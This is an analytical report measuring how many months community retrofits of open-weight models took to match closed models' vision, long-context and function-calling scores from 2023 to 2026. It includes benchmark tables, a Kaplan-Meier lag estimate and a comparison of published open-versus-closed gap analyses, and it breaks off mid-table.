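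The Berkeley leaderboard's test has gone through three versions, according to Salesforce, which later worked with Berkeley on an audio edition. Its creators wrote the questions for version 1. Version 2 added thousands of functions and requests contributed by hobbyists and companies, and version 3 moved to tasks with several turns and steps. Each change altered which models were ahead, so a lag measured on the leaderboard means little unless the version is given.

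On 13 March 2024, nine months after OpenAI released function calling, Willison (2024) noted that Berkeley's own Gorilla was the only non-proprietary model in the top ten of Berkeley's function-calling leaderboard. In June, Liu and colleagues reported that a 7B model trained on function calls they had checked ranked sixth, ahead of GPT-4o. In mid-July, Groq announced two Llama 3 models built with Glaive. The 70B version scored 90.76 and the 8B version 89.06. Willison listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 90.18 and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 at 88.29.

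Groq ran the test itself, with the public code, and its model led Claude by about half a point. It also checked its training data for test questions and found that 5.6% of the examples in the main training stage resembled them. Groq took this to mean "very limited to no overfitting". A few familiar questions could easily produce a half-point lead, though Groq's conclusion would be fair if the lead were ten points.

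Groq's fine-tuned Llama 3 lagged the January GPT-4 by 5.7 months. Meta didn't release Llama 3 until 18 April, 2.8 months into that period, and the retrofit took at most 3.0 months. The lag behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, was only about a month because Groq already had Llama 3 by then.

**Version 2.** By 3 September 2024 the order had changed. The *xLAM* team, who had trained their models before the new user-contributed questions came out, published a copy of the table from that date:

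| Rank | Model | How it received the functions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xLAM-8x22b-r | Function calling | 87.31 |
| 2 | GPT-4, January 2024 version | Ordinary prompt | 85.79 |
| 4 | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Ordinary prompt | 84.74 |
| 10 | GPT-4, November 2023 version | Function calling | 81.78 |
| 11 | Llama 3 70B, unmodified | Ordinary prompt | 81.59 |
| 13 | GPT-4, January 2024 version | Function calling | 80.87 |
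| 31 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary prompt | 76.31 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best native model in Groq's July comparison, had dropped to 31st place. The June 2023 GPT-4, the first model with native function calling, was still fourth. xLAM's lag was up to 14.7 months measured from that model and up to 7.3 months measured from the January GPT-4. These are upper limits because the table omits both of Groq's models, either of which might have passed these scores in July.

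xLAM's lead over GPT-4 depends on very few answers. The overall score works out as the plain average of ten categories, and some of those are tiny. In two categories that run parallel calls, the scores move in steps of 2 and 2.5 points, which implies about 50 and 40 questions. xLAM got five more right than GPT-4 in the first and two more in the second. Those seven answers are worth 1.5 points overall, which is the entire lead. xLAM was also better at holding back when no function fitted, by 75 to 61, and GPT-4 was six points better on simple calls.

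xLAM isn't a pure retrofit either. Mistral, which made the backbone, had already tuned it for function calling, so Salesforce improved an existing skill. The unmodified backbone scored 79.14.

### From single calls to whole conversations

A single correct call is easier than a series of them. In the *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), which compares a Brazilian company's models with OpenAI's on the Berkeley test, GPT-4o scores 87.42 on the expert-written single-turn questions and 41.00 on the multi-turn ones. The multi-turn questions require the model to plan a series of calls and ask for anything missing. Some omit a function or argument the model needs, and others place the useful information within long results.

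Retrofits that matched GPT-4 on single calls didn't always keep up on longer tasks. On ToolQuery, a set of 60 tasks that each take several lookups, xLAM-8x22b-r completed 41 and the January version of GPT-4 completed 45. These results come from the same paper and the same month as xLAM's first place on the Berkeley leaderboard.

Builders then began to train on multi-turn data, and scores rose quickly. The *FunReason-MT Technical Report* (2025) started with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which scored 15.75 on the multi-turn part of version 3. Training on synthetic conversations raised the score to 46.90, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, raised it to 57.75. A 32B model in *Close the Loop* (2025) reached 59.0, up from 32.0 for the Qwen2.5 model it was built on.

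Slightly earlier, in August 2025, *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) presented EGPO-4B, another 4-billion-parameter model. Its scores appear below next to the closed models' scores from the FunReason-MT report. Both papers report the same GPT-4o scores to two decimal places, so those scores probably come from the leaderboard or from the same settings.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
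| EGPO-4B | 84.92 | 56.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.72 | 54.75 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 77.21 | 42.50 |
| o3 | 53.01 | 38.38 |
| GPT-5 | 65.59 | 28.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.50 | 25.00 |

It is hard to believe that a model small enough for a laptop was better with tools than anything OpenAI or Google sold, as these scores imply. The closed models' results are the strange part, since GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 14 points below GPT-4o. The benchmark probably favors one particular way of making calls, which a small model can learn from thousands of similar examples but a general model wouldn't necessarily use. On ACEBench, a different test, EGPO-4B's multi-turn lead over GPT-4o was 6 points, compared with 14 here.

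The lag on multi-turn calls therefore looks short, about two to three months behind Claude Sonnet 4, but this estimate is among the least reliable in the record. Results from 2026 need even more care. *RC-GRPO* (2026) compares small retrofits of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on version 4 of the leaderboard, but its builders appear to have fine-tuned the small models on version 4 itself. A good score after such training can't show when a retrofit caught up with a native model.

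A test called tau-bench comes closer to the way companies use these systems. *SEAL* (2024) groups it with tests of the conversation between a user and an agent. One language model plays a customer who wants, say, to change a flight or return a purchase. The model under test has to follow the company's written rules while it looks up and changes records, and it passes only if the records are right at the end. The simulated customer responds to what the model says, whereas the user's messages in Berkeley's multi-turn questions are written in advance. A model that misunderstands the first request in tau-bench may spend the rest of the conversation fixing the wrong booking.

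This difference matters especially for retrofits, because their training conversations are more like Berkeley's questions than like conversations with a confused customer. A retrofit would probably do worse on tau-bench than its Berkeley score suggests.

### The dated record for function calling

| Test and score to match | Native model and release | First retrofit to match it | Lag in months | Source of scores |
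|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM's task test, 64.8 | ChatGPT, 13 June 2023 | ToolLLaMA (66.7), July 2023 | Under 2 | Qin and colleagues |
| ToolLLM's task test, 71.1 | GPT-4, 13 June 2023 | None in July 2023 (best: 67.3) | Still open, under 2 months old | Qin and colleagues |
| Berkeley version 1, 88.29 | GPT-4, January 2024 version | Groq's Llama 3 8B (89.06), 17 July 2024 | 5.7 | Groq; Willison |
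| Berkeley version 1, 90.18 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Groq's Llama 3 70B (90.76), 17 July 2024 | About 1 | Groq; Willison |
| Berkeley version 2, 84.74 | GPT-4, 13 June 2023 | xLAM-8x22b-r (87.31), by 3 September 2024 | Up to 14.7 | *xLAM* |
| Berkeley version 2, 85.79 | GPT-4, January 2024 version | xLAM-8x22b-r (87.31), by 3 September 2024 | Up to 7.3 | *xLAM* |
| Berkeley multi-turn, 42.50 | GPT-4o, November 2024 version | EGPO-4B (56.25), August 2025 | Up to 9.3 | *Reasoning through Exploration* |
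| Berkeley multi-turn, 54.75 | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | EGPO-4B (56.25), August 2025 | Up to 3.3 | *FunReason-MT Technical Report*; *Reasoning through Exploration* |

As with vision, "first" means first among the models in these sources. The lags in the multi-turn rows are the most likely to be overestimates, since a larger retrofit may well have reached those scores before a 4B model did.

In single-call tests, fine-tuned open models lagged native function calling by one to fifteen months. The fifteen-month lag is measured against the oldest GPT-4, so it is how long people with only open weights had to wait for function calling as good as OpenAI's first version. The one-month lag is only how long Claude kept a small lead, which disappeared in the next version of the test.

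### How much comes from the software

A tool-using system is a model plus a program that runs its tool calls in a loop, and improving either one can raise the score. To separate the two effects, Qin and colleagues tested each model with two programs. In the first, ReACT, the model writes a thought, makes a call, reads the result and repeats, following a single path. The second, a tree search, lets the model go back and try another path when one isn't working.

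| Model | Single path | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna and Alpaca (LLaMA models tuned only for chat) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 |

Switching from a single path to a tree search did not help the open models that had no tool training, but it more than doubled the score of the one that had, putting it ahead of GPT-4 using a single path. Part of the improvement comes from extra attempts. When Qin and colleagues let ChatGPT repeat the single path until it had cost as much as the tree search, its pass rate on a preliminary test rose from 35.3% to 44.5%, compared with 63.8% for the tree search.

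The lag is hard to date because it depends on which program runs each model. ToolLLaMA trailed GPT-4 by 28 points with the single-path program and by 4 points with tree search. A developer who tests a backbone with a simple loop would badly underestimate it, and anyone can improve the loop later without changing the weights.

Prompt format also affects the scores. The Berkeley table for September 2024 lists many closed models twice, once with the vendor's function-calling feature and once with the functions described in an ordinary prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the January GPT-4 scored five points higher and Claude 3 Opus 19 points higher. If only the function-calling scores count, xLAM's lead over the best closed model grows from 1.5 points to 5.5. A fair estimate of the lag should use each native model's higher score.

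Salesforce also reran the 60 ToolQuery tasks with the instructions in the format it had used to train xLAM. GPT-4 fell from 45 completed tasks to 34, GPT-4o fell from 38 to 22, and xLAM-8x22b-r rose from 41 to 44. The change of format alone turned xLAM-8x22b-r's deficit of four tasks against GPT-4 into a lead of ten.

Some software raises scores without any tool training by outsiders. The company .txt, whose Outlines program forces a model's output into a required format, reported 96.25% for Microsoft's open Phi-3-medium on the simplest Berkeley category and 94.5% for the January GPT-4. These are a vendor's figures for one easy category, but they fit the rest of the evidence, since a small model can choose the right function and still lose points over a misplaced bracket.

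The share that fine-tuning contributes has fallen as backbones have improved. *ActionStudio* gives scores before and after Salesforce's training on the test named after NexusRaven, where GPT-4o scored 0.889:

| Backbone | As released | After Salesforce's training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.772 | 0.969 | 0.197 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.821 | 0.884 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.031 |
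| Mistral 12B | 0.923 | 0.954 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.925 | 0.951 | 0.026 |

By March 2025 three of these five backbones were ahead of GPT-4o as released. The same had happened with long context by mid-2024. The retrofit still helps with tool use, but for simple calls the backbone's release date is often more important.

### Web research

A search agent runs the same loop with one tool that searches the web and another that opens pages, often for dozens of rounds. OpenAI launched deep research, a search agent that writes a report with sources, in February 2025. BrowseComp and GAIA are suitable benchmarks for the comparison with open systems. BrowseComp questions are about facts that are hard to find but easy to check, while GAIA questions are practical and may require browsing, reading files and some calculation.

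The date the gap closes is harder to settle for search agents than for single calls. Published search software may score well while sending every question to a closed model, whose developer can still cut it off. For someone about to publish weights, the gap closes only when a downloadable model reaches the same score, with any software.

Deciding whether that model is a retrofit requires a second run with the same software and the backbone without fine-tuning. If the backbone does nearly as well, the ability comes from the software, and every similar open model gained it the day that software came out. ToolLLaMA's results suggest that neither the software nor the fine-tuning is enough alone, at least for a backbone as weak as those of 2023.

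The Berkeley team has since added web search to its leaderboard. Pelican-VL's developers included that category in their table and called their model competitive overall with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-nano. Neither is a good stand-in for deep research, and GPT-5-nano is the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

Web research also depends on long context. Replies from web services were already too long for Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens, so Qin and colleagues doubled it with position interpolation before training ToolLLaMA. Web pages are longer, and an agent has to keep many of them in context at once. A base model with a short window therefore needs retrofits for both long context and tool use before it can do web research.

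## Testing whether the lag shrank between 2023 and 2026

The dated record can't show that community retrofits got faster. It contains 17 distinct gaps between a native model and the first retrofit to match it, none of which opened after August 2025, and the apparent drop in the lag is small enough to be due to chance. Studies of open models in general have far more data, but they disagree on whether the gap is shrinking, and they don't track community retrofits.

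### Seventeen gaps

The records for vision, long context and tool use have 23 rows that compare scores. Some rows compare the same two models. For example, a single InternVL2 release passed GPT-4V on two benchmarks. The table below merges rows that share a native model and a retrofit, as well as the four RULER scores of GPT-4 Turbo that no retrofit reached. It leaves out advertised context windows, because a model can accept a long text without being able to use it. Where only the month is known, the lag is measured to or from the 15th. A plus sign marks a gap that was still open at the last check.

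| Native model | Test | First retrofit to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | | | |
| ChatGPT, June | ToolLLM's task test | ToolLLaMA | 1.1 |
| GPT-4, June | ToolLLM's task test | None | 1.1+ |
| GPT-4, June | Berkeley version 2 | xLAM-8x22b-r | 14.7 |
| GPT-4V, September | MMBench | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 4.2 |
| GPT-4V, September | MMMU validation, MM-Vet v2 | InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 9.2 |
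| GPT-4V, September | MMMU test | InternVL2.5-78B | 14.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November | RULER: retrieval, question answering, 16K length | Gradient's Llama 3 70B | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November | RULER: tracking, aggregation, 32K and 64K lengths | None | 8.5+ |
| **2024** | | | |
| GPT-4, January version | Berkeley version 1 | Groq's Llama 3 8B | 5.7 |
| GPT-4, January version | Berkeley version 2 | xLAM-8x22b-r | 7.3 |
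| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February | RULER: 128K length | None | 5.2+ |
| GPT-4o, May | MMMU validation | InternVL2.5-78B | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, May | MMMU-Pro | None | 7.1+ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | Berkeley version 1 | Groq's Llama 3 70B | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, November version | Berkeley multi-turn | EGPO-4B | 8.8 |
| **2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May | Berkeley multi-turn | EGPO-4B | 2.8 |
| GPT-5, August | MMMU validation | None | 0.3+ |

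Gradient's 5.4 months is a minimum and xLAM's two values are maximums, because the exact release dates are missing.

Whether the lag appears to shrink depends on how the closed gaps are grouped. Grouped by the native model's release year, they average 8.2 months for 2023, 6.0 for 2024 and 2.8 for 2025, though the 2025 figure is a single gap. Grouped by the retrofit's release year, they average 1.1 months for 2023, 7.7 for 2024 and 5.8 for 2025. Neither grouping has any closed gaps for 2026.

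The only like-for-like comparison is on the MMMU validation set, where the lag fell by about two months between GPT-4V and GPT-4o. That reduction depends on InternVL2.5-78B's one-point lead.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The averages above ignore the five gaps that never closed, which biases them towards short lags. The Kaplan-Meier estimate keeps these gaps in the count for as long as anyone was watching them. It gives the share of gaps still open after t months:

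S(t) = product of (1 − d/n), over every time up to t at which a gap closed

Here d is the number of gaps that closed at that time, and n is the number still open and under observation just before it. Each factor is the share of those n gaps that stayed open at that time. An unclosed gap counts in n until its last check, then drops out without counting as closed.

The GPT-5 gap drops out first, at 0.3 months, leaving 16 gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap is the first to close, at 0.9 months, which lowers S to 15/16, or 94%. ToolLLaMA closes the next gap at 1.1 months, which multiplies S by 14/15 and lowers it to 88%. GPT-4's gap on the same test then drops out, so 13 remain when the next one closes.

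| Months | Gaps still watched (n) | Gaps that closed (d) | Share still open, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| 1.1 | 15 | 1 | 88% |
| 2.8 | 13 | 1 | 81% |
| 4.2 | 12 | 1 | 74% |
| 5.4 | 10 | 1 | 67% |
| 5.7 | 9 | 1 | 59% |
| 7.1 | 8 | 1 | 52% |
| 7.3 | 6 | 1 | 43% |
| 8.8 | 4 | 1 | 32% |
| 9.2 | 3 | 1 | 22% |
| 14.7 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The median lag is 7.3 months, the point where S first drops to half or below. The median of the closed gaps alone is 6.4 months, so correcting for the gaps still open adds about a month. Using all 23 rows instead of merging the repeats would raise the median lag to 8.8 months.

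An estimated 59% of gaps are still open six months after a native release, but with only seventeen gaps, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 85%. The true uncertainty is larger because the gaps aren't independent. Only nine retrofits account for all twelve closed gaps, and a single release from Shanghai AI Laboratory closed two of them.

Kaplan-Meier also assumes that gaps no longer tracked would have closed at the same rate as the rest. That is doubtful for long context, since by mid-2024 builders had less reason to extend a model that already came with a long window. Some of those gaps may never close, which would make the 7.3-month estimate too short. Retrofits missing from the record would instead make it too long.

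Separate curves for 2023 and 2024 give median lags of 9.2 and 7.3 months. By the log-rank test, which compares two such curves, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 29% of the time if the two years were really alike. The record has twelve closed gaps, but by the standard sample-size formula, about 65, split evenly between two periods, would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate at which gaps close.

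### Six trends for open models in general

Larger datasets exist for the gap between all open models and all closed ones. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), by the founder of Doubleword, measures this gap on 18 benchmarks. Together with the analyses already introduced, that makes six answers to whether the gap has shrunk.

| Analysis | What it found over time | Yardstick |
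|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues | Closing time halves with each era, down to 4.8 months | A new set of benchmarks for each era |
| yaroslavvb | 9.8 months in December 2024, then about 2 to 3.5 | One version of the Artificial Analysis index for all dates |
| Epoch AI | 3 months on average to October 2025, 4 in early 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| The 17-benchmark comparison | Smallest around January 2025, growing since | Fixed score thresholds on each benchmark |
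| Dborin | Flat, at just under 5 months | Average over 18 benchmarks |
| Raschka | 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025, 64 in November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

The disagreement is mostly about method. The same three open releases get very different lags depending on who measures them:

| Open release | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 1.1 months, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Epoch AI) | About 20 months, first to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo (Cloutier and colleagues) |
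| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 7.5 months, level with GPT-4o (Cloutier and colleagues) | 9.8 months, level with Claude 3 Opus (yaroslavvb) |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months, level with o1-preview (Raschka) | Not level; DeepSeek's May 2025 update was, after 8.5 months (Cloutier and colleagues) |

On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code, no open model had matched o1-preview 11 months after its release.

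### Choosing the models and the eras

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents). For each era, they measure how long open models took to surpass the closed model that began it.

In the first era, the target was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7 on a composite of four benchmarks. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, and no open model passed the target until Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July 2024, almost 20 months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In the reasoning era, the May 2025 version of R1 passed o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

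Llama 3.1 405B can be 20 months behind by this method and one month behind by Epoch's because it passed several levels at once. Its release closed an old gap at GPT-3.5's level and a recent one at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Cloutier and colleagues report the age of the old gap. Raschka and yaroslavvb look only at the level the new model reached, where the gap tends to be the most recent one it closed.

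The halving also depends on which model marks the start of an era. Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the agent benchmarks they ran themselves. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. By that measure, the closing time falls by less than a third, from 8.5 months to 6, instead of halving.

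Closed companies also release frontier models more often now. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between frontier releases at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the closing times by these intervals gives about 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. By that measure, open models stayed two to three closed releases behind throughout, and the lag in months shrank because releases came closer together. The lag in months is still the right measure for predicting when a capability will spread. But the halving is weak evidence that open developers got better at catching up, and it would probably stop if closed companies slowed their releases.

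Release dates may also understate a lead, because a company that spends longer on safety testing releases later, which makes its rivals look quicker. Cloutier and colleagues rejected this as an explanation for the halving because OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training, while they estimate that Anthropic held Mythos for at most 114 days before releasing Fable.

### Changing the benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that most benchmarks stop being useful within months or years because the best models all score near the top. Any comparison across three years therefore has to change tests along the way, which can be done in three ways.

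Cloutier and colleagues use new tests for each era and compare models only within that era. This keeps every test informative, but it makes a month of lag on grade-school maths in 2023 hard to compare with a month of lag on software engineering in 2026.

yaroslavvb applies one recent version of the Artificial Analysis index to every model. That makes the scale consistent, but, as the Solar Mini case showed, hard recent tests are poor at ranking old models. This may explain why DeepSeek V3 comes out level with Claude 3 Opus, a model almost ten months older, while Epoch's October 2025 table has it more than five points ahead. The widest gap on yaroslavvb's chart, from which the later improvement is measured, is therefore one of its less reliable points.

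The third way is to link the tests statistically, as Epoch's index and the Progress Index that Raschka used both do. Artificial Analysis estimates its version with item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their results link the two scales, so a model that took only the old test can be compared with one that took only the new. The comparison is less reliable when fewer models took both. Epoch's estimates for old models also change as new results come in. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 139.6 in its October 2025 table and 142.2 in the one from May 2026.

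### Deciding what counts as caught up

Epoch AI calculated its two averages, 3 months and later 4, in different ways, so they don't clearly show a rise. The 2025 calculation draws one line for the best open model and one for the best closed model, and measures the horizontal distance between them at every score level. Its unrounded result was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later figure of 4.

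For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked back for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it redrew its benchmark scores at random many times and refitted the index each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of those trials.

This rule makes a large difference for Kimi K2.6. Moonshot released the model on 20 April 2026 with an index score of 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 (150.0) but behind Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released on 18 November 2025. If an open model has to score strictly higher, Kimi was at least five months behind at release. If it counts as level with every closed model of 2025 under the 5% rule, its lag starts on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and is 2.4 months. Across the whole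 period, the strict rule raises Epoch's average lag from 4 months to 6.

Lenient matching makes sense for ranking models, since a difference of a point or two may be noise. It is a poor choice for a developer about to publish weights, because "not significantly worse" can mean that nobody has run enough tests to detect the difference. The gap therefore seems to shrink when there is little data.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days between. Raschka's timeline and yaroslavvb's chart use release-day lags, when each model's lag is smallest, while Epoch's daily average also includes the days between releases.

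### Public and private benchmarks

In the 17-benchmark comparison, which covers about 110 closed gaps, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions are unpublished. The most likely reason is that developers train on public questions or close copies of them. Epoch AI thinks its own figure understates the gap for the same reason.

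In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026), who writes the Interconnects newsletter, describes how open models can keep up on benchmarks without anyone cheating. Leading American companies pay very large sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Companies a step behind, often Chinese, buy similar environments later at a steep discount. They keep up on benchmarks that an environment can copy or that can serve as environments themselves. Open models remain far behind on tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, which are unlike ordinary training tasks. Lambert also thinks Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but he calls their models "genuinely strong".

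The private figure also has faults, several of which exaggerate the gap. Organisers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some private tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, and ARC's semi-private questions pass through the closed companies' servers during testing. If either exposure raised closed models' scores, those models crossed thresholds too early, which lengthens the measured lag. The public figure is probably too short and the private one somewhat too long.

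On both the public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. The two sets have no benchmark in common, so a quirk of one test can't explain the trend. The early part of the series is weaker because many scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers.

Contamination matters at least as much for retrofits. Their builders often train on data that resembles the test, as the LLaVA team did with AI2D, and most of the tests in the table of 17 gaps are public. If private tests of vision and tool use had existed for the whole period, the measured retrofit lags would probably be longer.

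### The line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

In June 2026 Dborin plotted the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and noted that it had been shrinking since about summer 2024. His line of best fit, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December 2026.

When Raschka compared models on that date, the best closed one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the gap was about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from an American company, was 177 days behind.

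The check is inexact because Dborin fitted the line to the Intelligence Index, not the Progress Index. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the Intelligence Index to prevent developers from training on most of it. The line therefore can't be extended on its original scale. But a lag of zero would have required an open model to lead the whole field, and none did.

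Dborin published his own rebuttal before that date arrived. He repeated the analysis on the 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis reports and found that the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the gap on most other benchmarks had grown moderately. A headline index that gives coding a lot of weight will therefore show open models catching up even if they are falling further behind in other areas.

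A straight line is also the wrong model for the lag. The lag rises with each closed release and falls with each strong open release, so a line fitted from one of the peaks will almost always slope downward. A line through the retrofit averages of 8.2, 6.0 and 2.8 months reaches zero during 2026, but it would be equally unreliable as a forecast.

### Whether open native models explain the shorter gaps

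Even if the gap between open and closed models has shrunk, that is evidence about retrofits only if retrofits closed some of the individual gaps. Cloutier and colleagues name five open models that closed one (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3, the updated R1, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2). Raschka's examples add the original R1, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo. None of the nine is a community retrofit. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 caught up on agent benchmarks that test web search and computer use, so Moonshot and Z.AI must have trained tool use into them before release.

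General indexes can't isolate a retrofit's contribution. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, two of the nine tests in its current index include images, which go only to models that accept them. In one of the two, text-only models get text extracted by software instead. Adding an image encoder to a text-only model might therefore raise its score slightly, but the index wouldn't separate that gain from other improvements in open models.

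Open native models could still speed up retrofits indirectly, by giving builders a better backbone sooner. A rough test is possible for five of the closed gaps, where the dates of the native model, the backbone and the retrofit are all known at least approximately. The release dates of Yi, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 come from Epoch AI's table.

| Retrofit | Backbone and its release | Native model | Months until the backbone | Months from backbone to retrofit |
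|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | Yi-34B, 2 November 2023 | GPT-4V | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | Llama 3 70B, 18 April 2024 | GPT-4V | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Groq's Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, 18 April 2024 | GPT-4, January version | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| xLAM-8x22b-r | Mixtral 8x22B, 17 April 2024 | GPT-4, January version | 2.7 | Up to 4.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | GPT-4o | 4.2 | 2.9 |

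The wait for a backbone varied from about one month to nearly seven. The work after that took about three months nearly every time and showed no sign of getting shorter between January and December 2024. The lag on the MMMU validation set fell from 9.2 months to 7.1 only because the wait fell from 6.8 months to 4.2. Shanghai AI Laboratory's own work took slightly longer the second time.

Five cases from one year are limited evidence, and they cover only retrofits that matched a strong native model. Weaker retrofits appeared within days of Llama 3's release. But the pattern is consistent with the confound, because where the lag shrank, a better backbone arrived sooner and developers were no faster at adding vision to it.

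Open native models may also be why the record of retrofits stops. In mid-2024, new open models came with long context windows, which left outsiders little to add. The same may since have happened with vision and tool use. A search for retrofits that match the vision or tool use of a 2026 closed model turns up almost nothing measured on equal terms. Retrofitting may have slowed, or people may only have stopped measuring it.

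## What makes a retrofit catch up sooner or later

A lag measured in 2024 is a useful forecast only if its causes still apply. Retrofits took 9.2 months to match GPT-4V on MMMU's validation set, and most of that time was spent waiting for Llama 3 70B. If Meta had released that model three months earlier and Shanghai AI Laboratory had then worked at the same pace, the lag would have been about six months without any improvement in retrofitting itself.

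Researchers have tested some causes of the lag in controlled experiments, but the evidence for others, including demand, is circumstantial.

### Stronger backbones

In May 2024 the LLaVA team repeated its January recipe on stronger language models, with the same image encoder and about the same 1.35 million training samples. The table compares each language model's score on MMLU, a text-only knowledge test, with the MMMU score of the vision model built on it.

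| Backbone | MMLU (text) | MMMU (with images) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 47.1 | 35.1 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 52.1 | 35.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 61.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 41.7 |
| Yi 34B | 76.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 77.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 80.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4V, for comparison | 86.4 | 56.8 |

Across the eight backbones, each extra point on MMLU was associated with about 0.46 more points on MMMU, with a correlation of 0.92. The main exception is Mistral 7B, which scored higher than both Vicuna models on MMLU but lower than both on MMMU.

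A better backbone alone would not have closed the gap. On the same linear trend, a backbone that equalled GPT-4 on MMLU would score about 50 on MMMU with LLaVA's recipe, more than six points below GPT-4V. Matching GPT-4V's 56.8 would take a perfect MMLU score. InternVL2 passed GPT-4V less than two months later, but Shanghai AI Laboratory had changed the backbone, the encoder and the amount of training data together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

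The benefit of larger backbones may also level off. Another table in LLaVA's post gives the three largest nearly equal scores of 49.7, 49.9 and 50.1, but the lower figures above are probably right, because a follow-up post by LLaVA repeats two of them. The follow-up applied the recipe to eight sizes of Qwen1.5. MMMU scores rose from 29.4 at 0.5 billion parameters to 48.9 at 32 billion, then barely changed, reaching 49.1 at 110 billion. But the average over nine benchmarks kept rising, from 72.7 at 32 billion to 76.0 at 110 billion.

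Changing the encoder made much less difference. At the same image resolution, an encoder with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.3 over the nine benchmarks, and one with 0.3 billion averaged 63.4. Higher resolution did help with reading. Raising the input of OpenAI's CLIP encoder from 224 to 336 pixels a side increased the score on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, from 62.2 to 74.5.

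A strong backbone also matters less for questions that need little knowledge. On RealWorldQA, 765 questions about real scenes, LLaVA's model scored 60.0 with Llama 3 8B and 63.1 with the 110B backbone, and GPT-4V scored 61.4. People who only wanted to ask about photographs didn't have to wait for a better language model, but matching GPT-4V took longer on tests like MMMU, which also need knowledge and reasoning.

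### Adding vision late or from the start

Retrofitters always start late, because the language model has finished its training before they get the weights. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* estimates how much this sets them back. It trained a language model of 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, then continued the training on a mixture of 70% text and 30% captioned images. It compared several versions that differed only in how images entered the model. Each version got the same compute, equal to another 333 billion tokens of text.

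For three versions, the team also trained a counterpart with images included from the first training step. The scores are averages over 16 image question-answering benchmarks, measured after the same final round of instruction training.

| How images enter the model | Vision added late | Vision from the start |
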